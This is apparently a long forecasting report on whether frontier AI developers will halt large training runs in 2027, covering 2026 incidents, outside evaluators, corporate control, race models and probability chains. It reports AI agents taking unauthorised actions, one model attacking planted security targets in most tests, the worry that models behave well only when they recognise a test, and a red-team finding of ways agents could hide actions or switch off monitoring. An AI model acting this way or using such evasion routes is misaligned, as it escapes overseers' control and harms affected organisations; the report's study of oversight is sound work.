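OpenAI and Anthropic treated uncertainty in opposite ways. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, whereas Anthropic reported that it had not reached a factor of two while privately considering it plausible that it had. The cases also differ because a model that can attack well-protected systems is a more immediate danger than faster research. Still, the probability that a developer declares a trigger after a borderline result depends heavily on whether it must show that the model is dangerous or that it is safe.

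### Limits of tests and self-assessment

Once a model reaches the top score on a test, the test cannot show how far the model's ability extends beyond the hardest question. Astra's perfect score was consistent with both High and Critical ability, so OpenAI had to rely on newer flaws and expert judgement. Saturated tests can delay a firm finding of Critical ability, but they also make that ability harder to rule out. If developers keep acting on abilities they cannot rule out, saturated tests will lead to more halts.

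A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI ran simulated versions of the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognised the trap would get the same score as an aligned one. METR raised this general concern in its review of an earlier Anthropic model, according to PulseAugur, a site that publishes machine-written summaries. If developers accept such results too readily, they are less likely to detect dangerous behaviour than their test records suggest.

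Monitors depend less on test design, because they examine what models do in ordinary work, but they do not cover everything. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not monitor all of the training and other model use that involved tools. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that only about 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from the company's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. The chance of catching a single dangerous act in randomly chosen traffic can be no higher than that share. With three independent acts, the chance that at least one is eligible for monitoring is 98 per cent even at the lower figure (1 − 0.25³). This calculation does not cover the most worrying case, an agent that has learned to avoid the monitor, because its acts would not be independent.

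OpenAI has since added detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step. It estimates that monitoring now adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work being monitored. Better monitoring should produce more alerts in 2027, and therefore more short stops, even if the models behave no worse.

Many detected incidents do not lead to a halt. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, while reviewing its agents' past behaviour, informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by those agents. One incident can affect many organisations, and most cases may have been minor. But the company halted training only twice in 2026, so the previous section's assumption of ten serious triggers may be too low. If so, the estimated chance of a halt after each trigger is too high.

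Developers also assess their own models' risks. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who publicly defended Anthropic's redactions in November, is also its Responsible Scaling Officer and so helps decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. Zvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that would be hard to game. Self-assessment probably lowers the chance of a declared trigger most when declaring one would cost the developer a lot of money and the evidence is close to the threshold.

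### What outside evaluators changed

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. xAI did not take part, so outsiders have less evidence about it than about the other four developers in the model question. METR's later work, done inside developers over months, went deeper but covered only two companies.

| Work | Access | Limits | Publication |
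|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of Anthropic, 12 August to 29 October | Scores of unreleased models, training metrics, about 15 interviews | No use of the unreleased models; a few requests refused | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, monitor settings, about a dozen interviews | Two researchers, escorted on site; monitoring only as it stood on 21 July | Broad summary; no independent right to disclose redactions |
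| METR's team at Anthropic, from October | Six people with company laptops and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Some architecture details, customer data and legally privileged material off limits for publication | No prior approval needed |

The clearest gain was in detection. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) set out to estimate how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable the monitor. The researchers found a method agents could have used to hide hundreds of recent actions, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The Straits Times reports that the researchers used OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises. The exercise shows that outsiders can find weaknesses a developer missed, but it took two people three weeks to review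 a single system.

METR gave the public a second opinion on whether Anthropic had reached a threshold, which was a close call. Without METR's review, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's statement that the speedup had not reached a factor of two. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot weigh these for themselves. McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

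He clarified in his reply that this study was separate from the new programme of embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for independence, including that evaluators should not hold equity in the company. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier need permission to publish. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier so far, can publish freely and say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. So if METR considered a threshold crossed in 2027, it could say so while the evidence was still current.

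Timely access matters because developers finish models that the public never sees. According to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. A dangerous ability could appear in such a model months before any outsider could test it.

No known halt resulted from an outside evaluator's finding. Anthropic announced its pretraining delay 25 days after METR published, but it had already disclosed a delay in its October securities filing. METR had been working inside the company since August and may have influenced the decision privately, though neither side has said so. For now, embedded evaluators are a reason to raise the detection probability at OpenAI and Anthropic moderately, and the declaration probability by less.

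### The routes behind the 2026 pauses

A halt can follow a threshold finding, a security incident, a precautionary decision made without an incident, or a governance event such as a new law.

| Halt in 2026 | Route |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, RL training | Incident |
| OpenAI, largest RL run | Incident and threshold finding |
| OpenAI, held workloads | Incident, then threshold finding |
| Anthropic, RL environments | Incident |
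| OpenAI, September | Incident |
| Anthropic, next pretraining run | Precaution |

Incidents started three of the four episodes. The Astra finding contributed to the first of these and may explain why some of the work stayed on hold for so long, but OpenAI had shut down parts of its research infrastructure more than two weeks before the finding.

A forecast based only on threshold crossings would therefore miss most of the recorded halts. Using the method from the pause record, all four episodes give a recent rate of 0.18 halts per developer-month. The rate falls to 0.02 if we count only halts caused solely by a threshold finding, or 0.06 if we also include OpenAI's summer episode. The main count has only one month-long delay of the largest run, Anthropic's, and it was precautionary, so a threshold-only forecast would have no cases from which to estimate the rate of such delays.

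Incidents avoid much of the argument over whether to declare a trigger, because people can see that an agent has reached the internet without permission even if they disagree about what "Critical" means. Individual incidents are hard to predict, so the rate of past incidents is a better guide to future ones than the capability of the next model. Halts after incidents tend to be short because the developer can often find and repair the fault.

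A developer can take the precautionary route without a dangerous finding, as Anthropic's pretraining delay shows. Amodei had already argued in his September essay that work on risks needed time to catch up with capabilities, which had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Statements like this, staff transfers and securities filings are better evidence for this route than test scores. This route may be the most important one for the model question because it can delay a whole run before it starts.

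### Governance events

A governance event could be a leadership crisis, a new law or an international agreement. None of the 2026 halts began with one, so the estimate has to rely on reasoning about how such an event would cause a pause.

A leadership crisis could stop training if the staff who run it left, or if a new board wanted to review safety first. But when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, he returned within a week, with no known halt in training. A longer crisis would count under the model question only if the company gave safety or security as a main reason for delaying the run.

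A law could order a halt directly. Amodei's proposals, as Mathur describes them, would require companies to assess risks before training and let regulators block training they considered unacceptable. The Associated Press quotes his call for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. For this to halt training in 2027, Congress would have to pass such a law, the law would have to take effect in time, and a regulator would have to use it against a developer's largest run. If those steps had illustrative probabilities of 15, 50 and 20 per cent, the chance of all three would be 1.5 per cent. This route is easier to follow than the others because most of its steps happen in public.

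An international agreement would probably stop several developers at once. A forecaster should therefore estimate its probability once for the whole industry, since adding a separate chance for each of the five companies would count the same event five times. Even an agreement that doesn't order a stop may make a halt more likely by improving detection. Anthropic cited the White House Accord, a domestic agreement, when it announced METR's access in October.

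## Who decides on a halt and how competition affects the decision

A declared trigger has no effect until someone with authority over the computing clusters orders a training run to stop or start late. At all five developers in the model question, that person is normally a senior executive. Boards, trusts and shareholders have the formal power to overrule executives, but most would need weeks or months to do so.

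### Formal control at the five developers

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. It has appointed the company's directors since the October 2025 restructuring and can replace them. Under an agreement OpenAI made with Delaware's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee also reviews how OpenAI develops its models, so it could press for a training halt, but its power to order one is less clear.

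Since Anthropic's listing in November, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has had the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on other shareholder matters through Founder LLC, in which each has one vote. Public shareholders hold the other 49.9 per cent.

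The trust cannot order a halt, and according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* it cannot dismiss the chief executive either. It would have to persuade or replace the directors it elected, and the board would then have to instruct or dismiss Amodei. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Zvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Amodei and McCandlish, who judge Anthropic's risk assessments, are both founders, so a halt would meet little resistance if they wanted it and would be hard to start if they opposed it.

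In August 2026, Alphabet brought its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, closer to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the changes in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. 肖 (2026) reports in *谷歌AI人事动荡* that Demis Hassabis gave up running the laboratory to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Pichai.

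The change may affect decisions about halts. At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied "I think so". The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times in November that being at the frontier was "priority zero", as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. He was not answering a question about pauses, so the two remarks don't prove a change of policy.

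At Meta and xAI, one person can decide to halt training. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and holds a majority of its votes. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that SpaceX's recent share offering concentrated power with him. Either man could stop a training run in an afternoon, and no one inside his company could force him to.

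| Developer | Who can order or end a halt within days | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive and senior staff | Company board; the foundation, by replacing directors |
| Anthropic | Chief executive | Board; the trust, by replacing directors |
| Google DeepMind | Kavukcuoglu or Pichai | Alphabet's board; its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through their votes |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | No one in practice |
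| xAI | Musk | No one in practice |

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

The best evidence on whether a board can enforce its decisions comes from OpenAI. In November 2023 its directors fired Sam Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. They had clear legal authority and no duty to maximise profits. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capital firms and the company's own staff campaigned against the decision. Nearly all the employees, many of whom held valuable shares, signed a letter threatening to leave. OpenAI reinstated Altman after five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

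The directors had not tried to stop a training run, so this is indirect evidence about halts. They also explained themselves poorly, and a board that published a frightening test result might keep the staff on its side, or at least divide them. But the outcome suggests that a board cannot hold out for a month against the executives, investors and staff together, and the model question requires a halt of more than a month.

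After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel told worried clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Anthropic has since given its founders more formal power than Altman had then, so a board that defied them would probably be in a weaker position than OpenAI's was.

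### Why the forecaster needs the chance of action within weeks

OpenAI's staff shut down its container service on the day they discovered the July breach. A board can rarely act that fast. Directors usually have to learn of the problem from the executives whose judgement they may want to question, then take advice and meet. By then the staff may have repaired the fault, or the run may have finished. No one has reported that a board vote led to any of the 2026 halts.

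The forecaster should therefore estimate the probability that a developer's leaders stop the run within a few weeks of a trigger. If this is 40 per cent, and the board would force a halt in 2 per cent of the remaining cases, the total is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 41 per cent. Doubling the board's figure to 4 per cent would add only about one percentage point, whereas any change in the estimate for the leaders would change the total by almost as much.

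Boards have some influence even without voting. Executives may halt a run because they expect the directors to ask about it, and directors may object to an early restart. The estimated probability that the leaders pause training already includes both effects, so adding them under the board would count them twice.

### Staff, investors and governments

Staff have more practical power than most shareholders, because a developer cannot train a model without them. In 2023 OpenAI's employees used that power to get an executive reinstated. Staff could also use it to demand a halt, but their shares lose value if the company falls behind. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which made a more modest request, urging the US government to support international work on the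 tools needed to pace AI development. The letter could make later halts easier to verify, but it put no company under immediate pressure to stop.

Staff also have a less visible influence through recruitment. Amodei writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He is describing his own company's strategy, so the claim needs independent support. The effect is also more plausible for published research or outside testing than for a halt, which many ambitious researchers would dislike.

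Investors rarely have the votes to block a halt at these companies, though they can make one expensive. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old. The company has also committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, which it must pay regardless of business conditions. A delay in pretraining would not reduce sales immediately, because the finished model would have been months away, but it would reduce them later if the current models became outdated before their successor was ready.

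OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, the year the model question covers. The sale would give its executives a stronger reason to avoid a costly halt, but it would also make any halt they ordered more likely to appear in a public filing.

Governments can act on finished models more easily than on training. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. However, the act generally does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, so a European order is much more likely to cause a release hold than a month-long training halt.

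No US federal statute expressly lets an agency stop a training run. A president might try to use emergency economic powers, but no one has tested them for this purpose and a developer would probably sue. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could go to court to enforce their agreements with OpenAI, since they supervise its foundation as a charity. A direct power to block training exists only in proposals. One of these, Amodei's, would let public agencies or licensed private testers use that power, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Governments can also discourage halts, for instance by treating the race with China as the more urgent danger.

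### When stopping alone pays

A simple game shows how a competitor affects the decision. Two equally strong developers, A and B, share a market worth 100, and each is considering a ten-week pause to fix a safety problem. A developer that pauses alone loses one point of market share a week, so it ends with 40 and its competitor with 60. A disaster would leave both with nothing. The chance of a disaster is 30 per cent if both continue, 25 per cent if one pauses and 5 per cent if both pause.

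Each payoff is the developer's share multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. A developer that pauses alone gets 40 × 0.75 = 30. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 47.5, 47.5 | 30, 45 |
| A continues | 45, 30 | 35, 35 |

A does better by making the same choice as B. If B pauses, A's payoff is 47.5 from pausing and 45 from continuing. If B continues, A's payoff is 30 from pausing and 35 from continuing. If q is the probability that B pauses, pausing is better for A when 47.5q + 30(1 − q) is greater than 45q + 35(1 − q), which means q must exceed two-thirds.

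The shorter the pause, the less confident A needs to be that B will also stop. For a six-week pause, the developer that pauses loses only six points, and q need only exceed 27 per cent. For a pause of up to about three weeks, A gains by stopping even if B is certain to continue. In this example, competition would discourage a month-long halt but not a two-week pause for repairs.

The result also depends on how likely disaster is. If the chance of disaster when both continue were 50 per cent instead of 30, continuing together would be worth only 25 to each, so A should pause for the full ten weeks whatever B does. If the risks were 10 per cent with both continuing and 8 per cent with one pausing, A should continue whatever B does, although both would be better off pausing. Only an enforceable rule would help in that case, because A would gain by breaking a promise to pause even if B kept its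 own.

These figures are invented, and the game counts disaster only as a loss to the two companies. Leaders would be more willing to pause if they also cared about everyone else's losses, and less willing if they doubted that their pause would reduce the risk at all. That doubt is probably closer to how Google or Meta would see an incident at another company's laboratory.

### What the race models predict

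The best-known formal model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and its chosen level of safety is the probability that no disaster follows. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that the model uses "enmity" to measure how bad a competitor's victory would be compared with a disaster. An enmity of 0.4 means the competitor's victory would be 40 per cent as bad.

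If the teams know each other's capabilities, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.4, that level is 0.25, which leaves a 75 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.4. Winning would give the second team a payoff of almost 0.4, against 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it let the leader win, so it would overtake. With twice the lead, or half the enmity, the chance of disaster would be 50 per cent.

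Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams and more information about capabilities can both increase the danger. A team that knows exactly how far behind it is knows how much safety it must give up to win. By this reasoning, halts should become rarer as the leading companies draw level. Shared ownership may weaken the effect a little. Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, so Google would lose less if Anthropic won than if OpenAI did.

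In the two papers by Fudenberg and Koh, companies can watch and respond to each other, which they cannot do in the older model. In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two companies develops its technology until it stops for good. Under perfect information, neither goes beyond the point where the proportional gain in profit from further development equals the risk of disaster, calculated as if the competitor's technology stood still. For example, a company would continue if another month of development raised all future profits by 3 per cent with a 2 per cent risk of disaster. At a 4 per cent risk, it would stop, because it knows its competitor would see this and stop too.

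The result no longer holds if news travels slowly or the companies distrust each other, meaning that each suspects the other would never stop under any circumstances. If news travels very slowly, in some outcomes neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. In a version with both problems, low trust always leads to disaster. With intermediate trust, the companies may stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust endless racing becomes very unlikely.

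In *Import AI 468*, Clark highlights the result that faster news can at first make an early stop less likely, because each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping becomes self-enforcing again only when news is fast enough. Clark concludes that a slowdown would need both shared information and ways to verify it. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, which has been arguing for such measures.

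*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models companies that can pause and resume, which fits a six-week delay better than a model of a permanent stop would. Safety research in the model advances at its own steady pace. If the risk is low, companies always race. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and which one happens depends on the companies' expectations. At high risk, always racing is no longer stable.

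The paper's algebra gives a rough threshold for this risk. Two companies that start out equal earn more by pacing together than by racing only if the yearly risk from racing is at least (1 − g) times the yearly profit growth that racing would bring, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed. If racing raises each company's profits by 20 per cent a year and safety research moves at half speed, the risk must be at least 10 per cent a year. Executives who privately put the risk below that would have no financial reason to slow down, though they might still do so on moral grounds.

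Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their latest models, because a company can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. The leading developers keep unreleased models, which is a reason to expect fewer matched halts than the simplest cases in the papers suggest.

### What antitrust law allows

Developers that agreed to pause together could break US antitrust law, depending on how they arranged it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without hearing any justification. A joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output, so a court might refuse to consider its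 benefits.

The legal risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. A company may lawfully decide on its own to stop, even under public pressure, because it has made no agreement with the others. A signed pact to pause together carries the highest risk. A middle option is for each company to contract separately with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

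A safety defence to an antitrust claim might fail even if a court agreed to hear it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous engineering. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient towards AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but a company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. The features that would make a pause credible, such as notification, verification and penalties, would also help prove that an agreement existed between developers.

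The federal antitrust agencies have opened an inquiry into collaboration among competitors, and new guidance from them could reduce the antitrust risk of a coordinated halt. A law requiring all developers to halt at the same threshold would largely remove it. Without either, the lawful way for a halt to spread in 2027 is for one company to stop and explain why, and for the others to decide separately whether to follow. That takes time, and until others follow, the first company alone bears the disadvantages of halting.

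### How competitors behaved in autumn 2026

Google released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) in the months before December. The last, Neon, came out in November, when Anthropic's next pretraining run was supposed to begin. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that the new models helped Google compete with OpenAI and Anthropic on standard tests. In August, after Google had postponed Gemini 4 twice, 肖 had described the company as falling behind.

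This appears to support the view that a lone pause only changes which developer leads. In a June essay that Felstead quotes, Anthropic likewise warned that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation Anthropic wanted. OpenAI has complained that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit.

But Google's releases are weak evidence about its response to Anthropic. A model released in November had probably finished most of its training before Anthropic disclosed its delay on 26 October. Google was also catching up after delays to its own models, so it would have released them anyway. Knowing whether Google went ahead with its next large training run on schedule would settle the matter, but Google has not published that schedule.

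Competitors also had little time to match most of the year's halts. OpenAI disclosed the hold on its largest run only ten days before lifting it, and its September pause ended about a week after it became public. Competitors had longer to respond to Anthropic's delay, which they knew about more than two months before the earliest restart date. None had announced a matching delay by 4 December, but that was only four days after Amodei explained the decision in full.

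The argument that restraint spreads between developers relies on examples of measures less demanding than a halt. Within days of Amodei's September essay, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord later recommended similar steps to the whole industry. On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI called for agreed limits on superintelligence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's essay was not simply a reply to Anthropic, because OpenAI had presented the idea behind its proposed metric, perplexity, eight days earlier.

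Competitors could verify little under the proposal. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because the figures depend on its internal code.

So far, competitors have copied evaluators and general principles, but none has clearly copied a halt. Anthropic disclosed a pause of RL environments two weeks after OpenAI's summer pause, but it followed incidents involving Anthropic's own models. A forecaster should assign only a small probability to one developer's halt causing another in the same year. An incident that exposed a weakness common to several developers could still lead them all to halt at about the same time.

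### Starting a halt and ending one

Competition probably has little effect on whether a developer stops after a serious breach, because staff may be unable to continue safely and they expect the interruption to be short. Competition has a much stronger effect on precautionary halts, because leaders can always put off one that no incident has forced. Most halts in 2026 followed incidents, and the one clear precautionary halt came from a company that had publicly argued for slowing down.

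Once a halt has begun, the developer's calculation changes because it cannot recover the weeks it has already lost. In the earlier game, suppose A is three weeks into a six-week pause that it began alone, and its market share is 47. If it restarts now with the problem unsolved, the chance of disaster returns to 30 per cent and its payoff is 47 × 0.7 = 32.9. If it finishes the work, its share falls to 44 and its payoff is 44 × 0.75 = 33. Finishing is very slightly better, although A would not have begun the pause if it had known B would continue.

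If B then releases a much better model and A's loss from waiting rises to two points a week, finishing is worth only 41 × 0.75 = 30.8, and A should restart early. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result in their model with reversible pauses, where the leader waits until either safety research or its competitor catches up. A competitor's progress can therefore end a halt before the safety work is done. According to Epoch AI research cited by Yeni Şafak, open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a six-week delay uses up roughly a third of that lead.

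A long halt may also affect how a developer behaves afterwards. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants were driven towards unsafe choices when they fell behind. The experimental game is much simpler than running a company, but executives who have lost a lead could likewise be tempted to lower the standard for restarting training.

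Other pressures discourage a developer from ending a pause early. A developer that has told the public and its investors how long it will wait would have to explain an early restart, and its staff may already have moved to other work. Anthropic did not shorten its delay in response to Neon's release in November. At the end of that month, Amodei was still saying that the company might extend it.

Forecasters cannot tell from the 2026 record how strong these forces are. OpenAI's restarts followed repairs and new safeguards, and no one has reported that a competitor's release sped up the restarts. Anthropic's decision in January will be more informative, because the company has set itself a standard and its competitors are releasing strong models while it waits. If Anthropic restarts on time and publishes evidence that it has met the standard, competition may have played no part. If it restarts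 without such evidence, forecasters should lower their estimates of how long a lone precautionary halt can last.

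## Building the conditional probability chain

A probability chain estimates the chance of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. One route to a month-long halt at one developer has four steps: a trigger occurs (T), the developer declares it (D), its leaders order a halt that covers the largest planned run (H), and that halt lasts more than 30 days (L).

### The chain for one developer and one route

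The formula is

P(T, D, H and L) = P(T) × P(D | T) × P(H | T, D) × P(L | T, D, H)

The vertical bar means "given". P(H | T, D), for example, is the probability that a developer's leaders order a halt, given that a trigger has occurred and the developer has declared it. Each step is conditional on every step before it, following the general rule in the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025).

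Suppose a developer has a 50 per cent chance of a serious security incident in the next six months. If one occurs, there is a 45 per cent chance that the developer treats it as a reason to stop some training. If so, there is a 40 per cent chance that the stop covers the largest run, and then a 25 per cent chance that it lasts more than 30 days. The chance of a stop of more than 30 days by this route is 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.4 × 0.25, or about 2 per cent.

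This formula is exact whether or not the steps influence each other. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) notes that the chain rule does not assume independence, and that if one event makes another more likely, multiplying their separate probabilities underestimates the chance of both. The usual mistake is to estimate the later steps for a typical company on a typical day, rather than for a developer that has just declared a trigger.

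### Board support and competitive pressure

Adding a step for everything that affects the decision, as forecasters are often tempted to do, can count the same factor twice. For example, a forecaster might take a 40 per cent chance that leaders halt training, then multiply it by a 60 per cent chance that the board supports them and a 50 per cent chance that competition is weak. The result, 12 per cent, is too low because the 40 per cent was already an average over supportive and unsupportive boards and over strong and weak competition.

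The table shows where such a 40 per cent could come from. The numbers are invented.

| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this level of competition | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the board supports a halt | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a halt with board support | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of a halt without it | 30% | 10% |
| Overall chance of a halt | 62% | 18% |

A halt can happen without board support or without weak competition, so multiplying by their probabilities wrongly excludes those cases. The two conditions are also correlated, because directors are more likely to support a halt when weak competition makes it less damaging to the company. The probability that both hold is therefore 40 per cent (0.5 × 0.8), compared with the 30 per cent that independence would imply.

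The same problem arises when a forecaster updates the odds after learning about both factors. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a forecasting system for AI models that starts from a base probability and multiplies its odds by a separate multiplier for each piece of evidence. This is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. In the table, the likelihood ratio is about 2.0 for news of board support alone and about 2.4 for news of weak competition alone. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives a 76 per cent chance of a halt, whereas the table gives 70 per cent.

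*LEAP* (2026), another forecasting system, reduces this error by grouping evidence from a common source and keeping one item from each group. Keeping only the news about competition gives 62 per cent, which is somewhat too low. Estimating the joint case directly, as in the table, is better than either shortcut when the forecaster can do it.

### When the company may be cautious or racing

Dependence between steps distorts the estimate most when one hidden condition affects every step. If a company's four steps have average probabilities of 50, 50, 50 and 30 per cent, multiplying them gives 3.75 per cent. That figure can be badly wrong if the company is cautious half the time and racing half the time, and its attitude shifts all four probabilities.

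| Step | Cautious | Racing | Average | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger occurs | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Developer declares it | 80% | 20% | 50% | 68% |
| Leaders order a halt | 80% | 20% | 50% | 76% |
| Halt lasts more than 30 days | 50% | 10% | 30% | 49% |
| All four | 25.6% | 0.08% | 3.75% | 12.8% |

The correct probability is the average of 25.6 and 0.08 per cent, which is 12.8 per cent, more than three times the product of the averages. Multiplying the probabilities in the last column gives the same answer without referring to the two attitudes, because each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Once a trigger has occurred, the company is four times as likely to be cautious as racing, so the chance of a declaration is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. The company is 94 per cent likely to be cautious after the declaration and 98 per cent likely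 after the halt.

Dependence raises the figure here because all four steps must succeed, and in the cautious half of cases they tend to succeed together. But dependence can also lower the figure. A racing company may well have more security incidents than a cautious one. If we swap the first row, so that triggers occur 20 per cent of the time at a cautious company and 80 per cent at a racing one, the true answer falls to 3.4 per cent, slightly below the product of the averages. Forecasters should therefore work out whether each step is more likely at a cautious company or a racing one before correcting for dependence.

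Real companies are harder to classify. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes Anthropic as both racing to build superintelligence and trying to lead on responsible practice. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches post, reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos model from February to June. Yet the company released two new models on 9 November, the month its next pretraining run was supposed to start. The forecaster has to give each attitude a probability instead of choosing one.

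### Combining five developers

If halts at five companies like this one were independent, the chance that at least one company had a month-long halt would be 1 − (1 − 0.128)^5, or about 50 per cent. If all five were always cautious together or racing together, the chance would be 77 per cent in the cautious half of cases and 0.4 per cent in the racing half, for an average of about 39 per cent.

Dependence between steps raised the estimate for one company, but dependence between companies lowers the estimate for five. A single company halts only if every step succeeds, so clustered successes make a halt more likely. One halt is enough for a Yes on the question about five companies, and clustering produces several halts in the same cautious year and none in the racing years. The expected number of halts is 0.64 either way, but a shared attitude raises the chance of two or more from 13 to 19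 per cent, and halts after the first don't change the answer.

A forecaster who used the average probabilities throughout would get 17 per cent for the five companies (1 − 0.9625^5). The larger error comes from ignoring dependence within each company, and ignoring dependence between companies partly offsets it.

Several influences, including commercial and political ones, would affect all five developers in 2027. A comment posted by Willison (2026) points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* predicts more scrutiny from Congress after the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, though President Trump has opposed broad restrictions.

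Coordination would make the companies' pauses depend most strongly on one another. Fudan University describes a proposal for a pause that would take effect only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify it. Jakub Pachocki proposed common capability limits in November, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, which would create a weaker dependence. He did not specify the first limit, so it is hard to say whether any developer would reach it in 2027.

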